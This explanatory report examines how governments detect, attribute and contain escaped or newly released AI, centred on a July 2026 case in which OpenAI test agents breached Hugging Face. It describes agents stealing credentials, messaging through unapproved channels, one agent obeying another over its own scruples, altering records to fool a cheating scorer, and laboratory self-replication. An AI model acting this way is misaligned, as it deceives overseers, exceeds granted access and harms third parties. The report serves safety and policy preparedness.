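# How governments respond to a newly released advanced AI: containment, assessment and the race to build rival systems

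## How an advanced AI gets out, and what a government can still do

When a powerful new AI system gets out, national security bodies have to work out what it is, who is responsible for it and what it can do. They may also have to check whether it has accessed sensitive data, and then restrict or contain it. Rival governments do much of the same work with less information, and decide whether to build a similar system. How much any of them can achieve depends heavily on how the system got out, because that determines whether anyone can still shut it down.

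### Weights, hosts and agents

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the weights costs almost nothing. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a fairly strong model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the specialised chips needed to run them can use the model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-122B on two such chips, which rent for five to eight dollars an hour.

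Some developers keep the file and let people use the model over the internet, through an app or a connection that other software can call. These are called hosted models, and they include most frontier models (the most capable at a given time). Other developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People often call open-weight models "open source", though their developers usually don't release the training data or training code.

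Most models have safeguards, mainly training to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting around these safeguards, usually by wording a request cleverly. The developer of a hosted model can watch for jailbreaks, close the accounts of people who use them and fix the weakness for every user at once. A determined user of an open-weight model hardly needs a jailbreak, because further training can remove the refusals, and the developer cannot see what happens on someone else's machine.

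An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions on computers, such as reading email, browsing the web, and writing and running code. It consists of a model and ordinary software that passes the model's outputs to the tools that perform these actions. Because of agents, officials now worry about what a system does as well as what it tells people.

Officials use the phrase "loss of control" loosely. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues reserves it for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, drew 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and compared them by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to interrupt. It distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national-level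 event by the economic threshold that US agencies use. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The bounded degree is the useful one for planning, because deviation hardly calls for a national security response and nobody would be left to respond to strict loss of control.

A system that its developer no longer controls is not necessarily out of control in this sense, because someone else, such as a thief who runs a stolen model, may direct it perfectly well.

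### Three routes out

An advanced AI can get out through planned release, through leak or theft, or by spreading itself. The table has separate rows for the two kinds of planned release, hosted and open-weight, because they leave a government in very different positions.

| Route | Who can switch it off | How many copies | What anyone can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release, hosted | The developer, or the cloud company it rents from | Many running at once, all on machines the developer owns or rents | Access, within hours; answers already given, never |
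| Planned release, open-weight | Nobody; each user can stop only their own copy | Unknown, and rising with each download | The listing on a download site |
| Leak or theft of weights | Whoever holds the copy | Anything from one to more than anyone can count | Nothing, short of seizing the machines |
| Self-spreading | Nobody at any single point; each machine's owner can stop one copy | Growing while it finds suitable machines | Nothing; defenders must disable every copy |

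A hosted release is easier to control because one company holds the weights. A government that wants to restrict the system has only that company to persuade or compel. The developer can also admit users in stages, starting with a small group, and stop if something looks wrong. But switching the model off can't reverse some effects of its release. Software the model has written keeps running, and a competitor that has collected enough of its answers can train another model on them, a technique known as distillation.

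Once a developer has published a model's weights, that power is gone. Download sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues judge in the safety report that this is a real obstacle for casual bad actors. Motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can fix a flaw discovered later only by publishing a new version and hoping that people switch.

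Even so, an open-weight release is not an emergency by default. Researchers and poorer countries get models they could never afford to train, users can keep private data on their own machines, and many more people can look for faults. One common proposal is therefore to judge each release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. But a long series of releases can each pass this test and together add a large risk. There is also no agreed standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares how the EU, the United States, China and Britain treat open-weight models, found wide differences in safety practice among both governments and developers.

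Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability in question. If that is right, a government that restricts a dangerous hosted model has only that long before something similar is free to download. The delay is still worth having, particularly if defenders use it to repair software.

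A leak or theft can give outsiders either access to the model or its weights. If they get access, say through a stolen password, the developer can cancel it, and the situation is again that of a hosted model. The developer can't do this if they get the weights, and what happens next depends on who took them. An activist or a careless insider may put the weights on the internet, which has the same effect as an open-weight release that nobody prepared for. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep its copy secret. There might be only one stolen copy, in a building where no court order applies, and the developer might not know about the theft.

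As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. In the same safety report, they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that private developers lack the classified intelligence on threats that governments hold. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, argues that efforts to contain the spread of such systems will probably fail, and cites the American developer Anthropic, which accidentally put 512,000 lines of its own code on the internet in March 2026. Such code may help a competitor, but nobody can run a model from it without the weights. The leak is therefore better evidence of how easily a careful company makes a mistake than that containment will fail.

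In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US government's readiness for AI emergencies, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warned that a leak or theft could badly weaken any later response. They therefore wanted protection in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

The last route is self-replication, which needs no human help, at least after the start. The AI copies itself to computers that its developer does not control, and the copies do the same. Black, Stickland and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, split this ability into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. They tested five frontier models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

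By May 2026, AI models could copy themselves onto other machines, at least under laboratory conditions. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, instructed models to break into deliberately weak test machines and set up working copies there. The most successful open-weight model did so in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. In one trial it copied itself along a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%, but it was installing Qwen, a weaker model, because a hosted model has no access to its own weights.

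There are good reasons to doubt that this would work as well outside the test. The researchers chose the targets, left out the usual defences and made sure that each machine had the right chips, which few computers on the internet have. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to soft jelly and thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network at every break-in would give the intruder away. That seems right for an ordinary company, but it is less reassuring for an AI data centre, which has suitable chips and where, as Air and colleagues point out, huge transfers are routine. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took to make with the median of 10 days a company takes to notice an intrusion.

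All of this concerns what models are able to do. The evidence on whether they would try it without instructions is less worrying. The UK institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations up to the end of 2025.

### Who acts

In the United States the work falls to several bodies, none of which exists mainly to deal with escaped or newly released AI:

- The National Security Council, in the White House, brings the departments together and puts options to the president.
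- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and similar services to defend their systems.
- The FBI investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the country.
- The Commerce Department decides which technologies need a licence for export.
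- CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, evaluates frontier models; it became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

Abroad, the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and researches their risks, but does not regulate them. The EU AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. In China, the Cyberspace Administration sets and enforces rules for public AI services, while the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage.

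The regulators and testers on this list have more power over companies than over copies of a model. Commerce can send a developer a letter, and a testing centre can examine a model that the developer hands over. Once the weights are elsewhere, more of the work falls to investigators, network defenders and spies. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues asked for a clearer division of responsibilities among the American agencies, along with written plans and regular drills.

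Events in 2026 gave these bodies a good deal to do:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to a group of chosen organisations.
- June: the US government issued an executive order on AI and, separately, an export order.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face.
- September: a summit took place that bears on whether rival powers race or coordinate.

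Nothing on that list is a self-spreading escape, and as of early December 2026 nobody has publicly reported one by a frontier system. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken into computers and out of confinement, but that full escape was still hypothetical. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into four categories, none of them self-spreading: a containment failure, a wrongly configured test, a weakness in how a coding tool trusted its host computer, and a controlled study.

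Two blog posts are weak evidence for such a broad negative claim. Reporting such incidents was also still voluntary in the United States in September, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Still, a system copying itself across other people's expensive chips would be hard to hide for long, much harder than a single stolen copy. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against self-spreading than against theft.

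Anyone planning for the third route has to work from exercises and from analogies with computer worms, terrorism and pandemics. The loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues is typical. A company under competitive pressure hands much of its research to its own AI, progress speeds up tenfold, and the safety staff begin to fear that the system could soon hack its way out and copy itself to a distant data centre. Wasil and colleagues wrote the scenario to expose gaps in the government's readiness, and they meant it only to be plausible. Plausibility is a sensible standard for choosing which drills to run, but officials can't use it to tell how probable the event is or how many hours they would have to respond.

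## Finding out what has happened and who is responsible

When an AI agent is found inside a company's computers, officials have to work out who, if anyone, is controlling it before they can choose a response. If criminals are running it, the police handle the case. If a foreign state is running it, the case goes to diplomats and intelligence services. If it escaped from a developer's laboratory by accident, officials may need to do little more than phone the developer, who can often stop it. It may also be acting on its own. If nobody can stop it, containment has to begin at once.

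These explanations are hard to tell apart at first. Victims see only what an intruder does on their own machines, and an agent can behave in much the same way there no matter who started it. The explanations also overlap, since an agent can escape by accident and then pick its own target. Something like this happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for downloading AI models.

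### How long it took

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf in *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters investigation carried by CTech. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

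The next day, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 19 July a security alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's network. On 20 July staff connected this activity with the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

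| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI makes contact as a customer | 17 July | 6 |
| A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 19 July | 8 |
| OpenAI connects its agents with Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI admits responsibility in public | 21 July | 10 |
| A White House official says the science adviser has had a briefing | 23 July | 12 |
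| OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 26 August | 46 |
| Outside researchers report at least 12 more affected websites | 9 September | 60 |

OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, about seven weeks before the alert, one of its teams noticed that an agent was leaving messages for other agents and that agents had reached the internet when they should not have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The longest delay came from this warning not reaching the right people. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what was going on.

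OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what had happened. Earlier versions of the monitoring existed in July, but OpenAI wasn't running them on these tests.

### Where the evidence comes from

The first evidence usually comes from the victim. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and it used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, a job that would normally take days. It began with hosted models from Anthropic, but they refused much of the work because it involved real attack material (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on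 its own machines. Government investigators could lose time the same way unless they arrange for a suitable model beforehand.

The log showed what the intruder had touched, but not who was behind it. The clues about motive were also ambiguous. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's later report, said that the agent ran destructive commands only as simulations and wasn't trying to break things. That care made vandalism unlikely, but it was consistent with spying.

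A developer's logs can establish who was responsible for an intrusion, as they did in July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. These matching traces in two companies' separate records are strong evidence that the agents were responsible. Hugging Face may therefore have had a pointer to OpenAI in its records before anyone recognised it.

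However, logs help only if someone reads them. OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and four people familiar with its testing told Reuters that the volume of data makes it hard to watch them all. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to check the logs.

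Agents can also tamper with logs. At OpenAI's request, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. They found that the agents had made a large effort to alter records of their own actions so that an automated scorer would not mark them as cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Investigators should therefore give more weight to records that the agents could not reach, such as the victim's.

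A developer may also keep what it finds to itself. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) reports that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and that they did not inform the FBI. They may well have been right, but a company is badly placed to rule out a foreign intelligence service, which would try to look like a private individual.

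Cloud providers can identify who rented a machine and when it was in use, but that customer may be another victim. In July the agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, and used it as a base for the main intrusion. Nolan (2026) reported in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the company's own platform was never compromised. Hugging Face later amended its account to make this clear. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as Modal would have accused either the innocent provider or its equally innocent customer.

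Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is most useful for finding out whether a foreign state is responsible. If a foreign intelligence service ordered the operation, its officers may discuss it. If they didn't, their messages may show that they are as surprised as everyone else. Interception helps less when an AI agent is acting without human direction, because there are no orders to intercept. Nor does a lack of intercepted orders rule out a state, since a careful one would try to leave none to find. Signals intelligence played no publicly known part in the July case.

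### What officials could have got wrong

The models behind the intrusion were OpenAI's own, running in an internal test for which the company had reduced their tendency to refuse. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said it didn't know which model was responsible, but suggested it might be a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions were wrong, and both implied that an outsider had decided to attack.

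Others made the same assumption. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* referred to "the attackers". ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, did the same in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a bulletin dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission.

An American official could easily have suspected China. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, released a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. Three months later an unknown intruder took credentials and private data from one of the world's main AI platforms, which looked like what Kratsios had described. Someone who blamed an open-weight model might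 instead have called for limits on such models. Those limits would have done nothing about the actual cause and would have taken away the tool Hugging Face was using to investigate.

OpenAI's message of 17 July would have added to the confusion, because it put the company on the list of possible victims.

Two pieces of evidence together should have put a laboratory accident among the leading possibilities, though neither pointed to OpenAI as the source of this intrusion. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them involving escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

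The most dangerous mistake would have been to think that the incident was over. Hugging Face had removed the intruder from its systems and said so, but OpenAI's agents were still active on OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its research computers. A government that treated the case as closed would have been wrong for at least three of the five days in which the source was publicly unknown. There is no public sign that any government acted on one of these mistakes. Five days is a short time for an investigation of this kind, but the agents had taken only two to get through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

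### Officials respond, and the case grows

The American government said little. On 23 July an official confirmed that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The FBI declined to comment that day, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), and was still declining a week later. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before hearing from OpenAI about the agents, but Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation. Police forces often refuse to discuss active cases, so the FBI's silence doesn't show that it did nothing, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the government had its own theory before OpenAI came forward.

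Within days, two members of the House, one from each party, proposed a bill on AI oversight, according to a Reuters report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. By early August, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden were blaming the weak response on the president's ties to the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI.

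On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies, in incidents going back to April, according to Aaj News' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens*. The earliest had gone undisclosed for about three months, compared with ten days for OpenAI's incident. In early August OpenAI reported two more breaches, hours after the White House had briefed AI companies on its plans for testing new models, according to Semafor.

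In September independent researchers, including the Nightingale collective, found signs of unauthorised activity on at least 12 more websites, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. They attributed it to a separate group of OpenAI agents, which had permission to use the web. Some of these agents had used other people's access keys to collect figures from an FBI crime statistics site, though they did not enter any private FBI database. OpenAI did not immediately respond. This attribution is weaker than the one in July because it rests on public traces, such as edits to a chemistry wiki, rather than on the records of both the developer and the victim.

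Officials should treat the first account of an incident's scope as a minimum. In the United States, they also depend on someone volunteering that account. Congress has passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents or who should investigate them, and the White House's plan for overseeing advanced models includes no process for public reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

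### Warning indicators

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a way for officials to see such an event coming. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The method separates an indicator, a behaviour that would in theory signal trouble, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. For example, troops gathering at a border would be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of them would be an indication.

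The paper's seven indicators came mainly from four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025. The July incident was a hard test of them because it happened five months after the paper appeared.

| Indicator | Meaning | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Partial: agents hid signs of cheating from an automated scorer |
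| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AIs to get round human control | Clear: about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | Doubtful: agents altered records, but mainly to fool a program |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Little: OpenAI was able to stop the tests and shut down the main model |
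| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Obtaining access, permissions or data beyond set limits | Clear: agents took credentials and private data |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that worked in training | Probable: OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar cheating |
| Drift | Gradually becoming less aligned over successive deployments | Unclear: unapproved messaging increased, but during training |

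Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also proposed a scale of severity:

- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any indicator.
- **Level 1:** indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in production, meaning in systems that are in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several production incidents show a consistent pattern.
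- **Level 4:** production incidents are widespread, a single case combines three or more indicators, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** the means of control have broken down, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale with few ways to contain it.

The July incident doesn't fit neatly into any one level of this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents then entered another company's production systems, which is at least level 2. Most of the description of level 4 also applies, since the case involved several indicators, concealment and real harm. The paper doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all the conditions for level 4 or just some of them. Level 4 seems the better fit, because the harm to Hugging Face didn't depend on where the agents had started. Level 5 is too high, since OpenAI's corrections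 worked.

A bigger problem for governments is that they couldn't have used the scale in time. The indicators compare what a system does with what its operator has authorised, and on 16 July nobody investigating the intrusion knew who the operator was. If a criminal had ordered the same intrusion, there would have been no loss of control. The detailed evidence of concealment came out on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's notice.

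A developer watching its own models is in a better position. But when OpenAI's team noticed the odd behaviour in late May, it would have rated only level 1 on the scale, which is little cause for alarm. Within seven weeks the same behaviour had led to something close to level 4. The levels mostly measure how far a problem has already spread, so they are a poor guide to how capable the system is and therefore how fast the problem could get worse.

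Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that there was not yet hard evidence that humans could lose control of AI, although they had found examples of all seven indicators. That claim has been difficult to maintain since July, at least for temporary loss of control over agents inside a developer's own tests.

### A rogue model or a careless test

People who agree on the facts of the July attack still disagree about what kind of event it was. On one reading, the models acted against their developer's wishes. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to go to Hugging Face, and Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, called the attack almost entirely self-directed in an interview carried by The Korea Times.

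The investigation by METR and Redwood supports this reading. It found that the agents already had a way of producing the answers to their test, and that they entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Early reports had said they were looking for the answers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's records also show that some agents declined to join in because they judged the activity unethical. Another agent in the records reasoned that it should not harm outside systems, but carried on after a different agent told it to go ahead. A model's written reasoning is not a perfect guide to why it acts, but these passages make it hard to conclude that the agents were simply carrying out an order.

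Other commentators emphasize human responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the AI had followed the instructions in its prompt. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blamed neglect of basic engineering practice. In Khlaaf's view, talk of autonomy and intent lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. Klonick (2026) adds in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that such hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

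OpenAI's own findings give these critics a good deal of support. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Reducing the models' refusals made sense, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, but that didn't justify leaving the monitoring off.

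But Cools goes too far in saying that the models followed specific instructions. The test called for complex attacks, but on the published evidence it didn't call for attacks on other companies. The exact prompt would help settle this, but OpenAI left it out of its August report, as Forlini pointed out.

On both readings, this was a laboratory accident, OpenAI was responsible for the test, and no criminal or foreign state was involved. The readings differ on what a government should do next. If the cause was a careless test, better engineering and clear liability would help a great deal. If the models themselves tend to behave like this, other laboratories and customers could see the same thing. The hundredfold drop suggests that the setting matters enormously, but even a small tendency can cause trouble when a company runs very many agents.

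A government that wanted to decide between them would need better access than anyone outside OpenAI has had. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at the company's offices for six days in total. Their inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, which leaves out the last six days before the alert, when the agents were moving through OpenAI's own network. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, but for now outsiders can carry one out only if the developer invites them in.

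## Deciding who is in charge and when it is an emergency

In the United States, an AI incident becomes a national emergency when senior officials decide to treat it as one, which they can do only if someone has told them about it. They have no public plan specifically for AI incidents. The closest is a 2016 procedure for cyberattacks.

### The procedure for cyberattacks

President Obama created the procedure in a directive called PPD-41. The directive includes a colour-coded scale with six levels of severity, according to SecurityWeek's *New Presidential Policy Directive Details U.S. Cyber Incident Response*. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* explains how the procedure works in practice. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant". The great majority fall below that because they pose no demonstrable risk to things like national security, the economy or public health,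 and victims handle them alone or with routine help.

The process usually starts when the victim reports a breach. Federal agencies have one hour to report a confirmed breach of their own systems. Other laws require some companies to report, but the plan relies mostly on companies reporting voluntarily. Federal technicians generally visit a company only if it asks or agrees.

In a significant incident, three departments can lead different parts of the response:

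- The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect and repair their systems.
- The Justice Department, through the FBI, investigates the attackers and tries to stop them.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence pulls together what the intelligence agencies know.

Officials can set up a "unified coordination group" to coordinate the agencies responding to a particular incident. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a White House body that works out policy for such incidents. Two or more agencies can also request one, and an attack on certain critical companies can trigger one. The coordination group has no commander, and it doesn't give any agency power over another unless the heads of both agree. A serious dispute would therefore have to go to the White House.

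In December 2024 CISA published a draft update that would apply from level 2 upwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. That would start the procedure earlier, but the people who would have to run it are short of staff. In June 2026 CISA was trying to fill 329 "mission-critical" posts, and the homeland security secretary had said it needed about 600 new employees, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Earlier that year Michael Duffy, the government's acting chief information security officer, brought together more than 60 federal cyber staff to look for weaknesses, and concluded that agencies could no longer handle a massive incident by sharing emails, phone calls and PDF files (FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*).

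### Where an AI incident fits badly

The severity scale is based on the risk an incident poses to the country, which is hard to judge before it has done any damage. Stolen model weights do no damage on the day of the theft, and an agent that has left its test environment may not have done any yet either. Both could get a low rating when acting would be easiest. Ordinary cyberattacks already present this problem. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* points out that the early stages of a significant attack can look routine.

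The procedure also assumes that the victim and the culprit are different parties. An AI developer can be responsible for an incident, hold the best evidence about it and be the only one able to stop it, as OpenAI was in July. The FBI may then be investigating a company whose engineers CISA urgently needs to talk to, and the company's lawyers may tell those engineers to say as little as possible.

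The Commerce Department runs the government's AI testing centre but is not one of the three lead departments. A coordination group could bring the centre in, but the 2016 plan is older than the centre and gives it no role. It is unclear when such a group should disband. After an ordinary attack, it can disband once the agencies no longer need its help to work together, but copies of leaked model weights may stay in circulation for years.

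### RAND's rogue-agent exercise

In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a much worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, each with different players. They played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

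The exercise opens just after a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

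In every run the players wanted to know who was behind the attack and, above all, whether China was involved. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players felt they couldn't respond decisively until they knew who was responsible.

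They also asked whether more attacks were coming. The less sure they were, the more willing they became to take aggressive and disruptive measures. They wanted to know which systems they could shut down individually, which infrastructure to disconnect first and how much economic harm their measures would do. Lacking anything better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which doesn't show what is most at risk.

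Some steps made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. This may be the exercise's most useful idea, because officials can act while investigators are still looking for the cause.

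Two of the four groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached a consensus. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Two groups also worried about how building shutdown switches into many kinds of connected products would affect security and civil rights. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, presumably because a compromised machine might ignore a software command.

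The players found three capabilities missing. The first was a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, work out where it came from and find ways to counter it. Most people with those skills work for AI companies, so the government might have to borrow them. The second was infrastructure that could survive such an attack, with backup systems and secure communications. The third was a detailed plan, written in advance, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

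This evidence has limits. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 players were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and the third group had only one current or former official. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The scenario was about loss of control, so it isn't surprising that players asked for ways to deal with a rogue AI. Players also got the right answer after a week. In July 2026 the public waited ten days from the start of a far smaller intrusion to get an answer, even though the developer came forward.

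The exercise gives some evidence of what officials would want to know, but it can't show how likely such an attack is or whether any of the proposed measures would work. Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as preparedness rather than prediction. Perhaps the most credible finding is that there is no plan, since people who have run departments would have a fair chance of knowing if there were one.

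A separate simulation suggests the same. In April 2025 a Washington think tank gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every case. That is a fair objection to a detailed plan, but it applies less to settling beforehand who decides and what should trigger a response.

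### Setting a threshold

In three exercises that RAND helped to run in Germany, the Netherlands and France, officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one when they could have been responding (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had backed the company that made it. The officials had to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product.

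A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers' safety policies had no consistent approach to escalation, and that nobody had set a clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found gaps in detection and containment. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Containment may fail if an AI system has taken control of substantial resources before anyone notices. The report recommended mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, regular drills and containment measures that developers prepare in advance.

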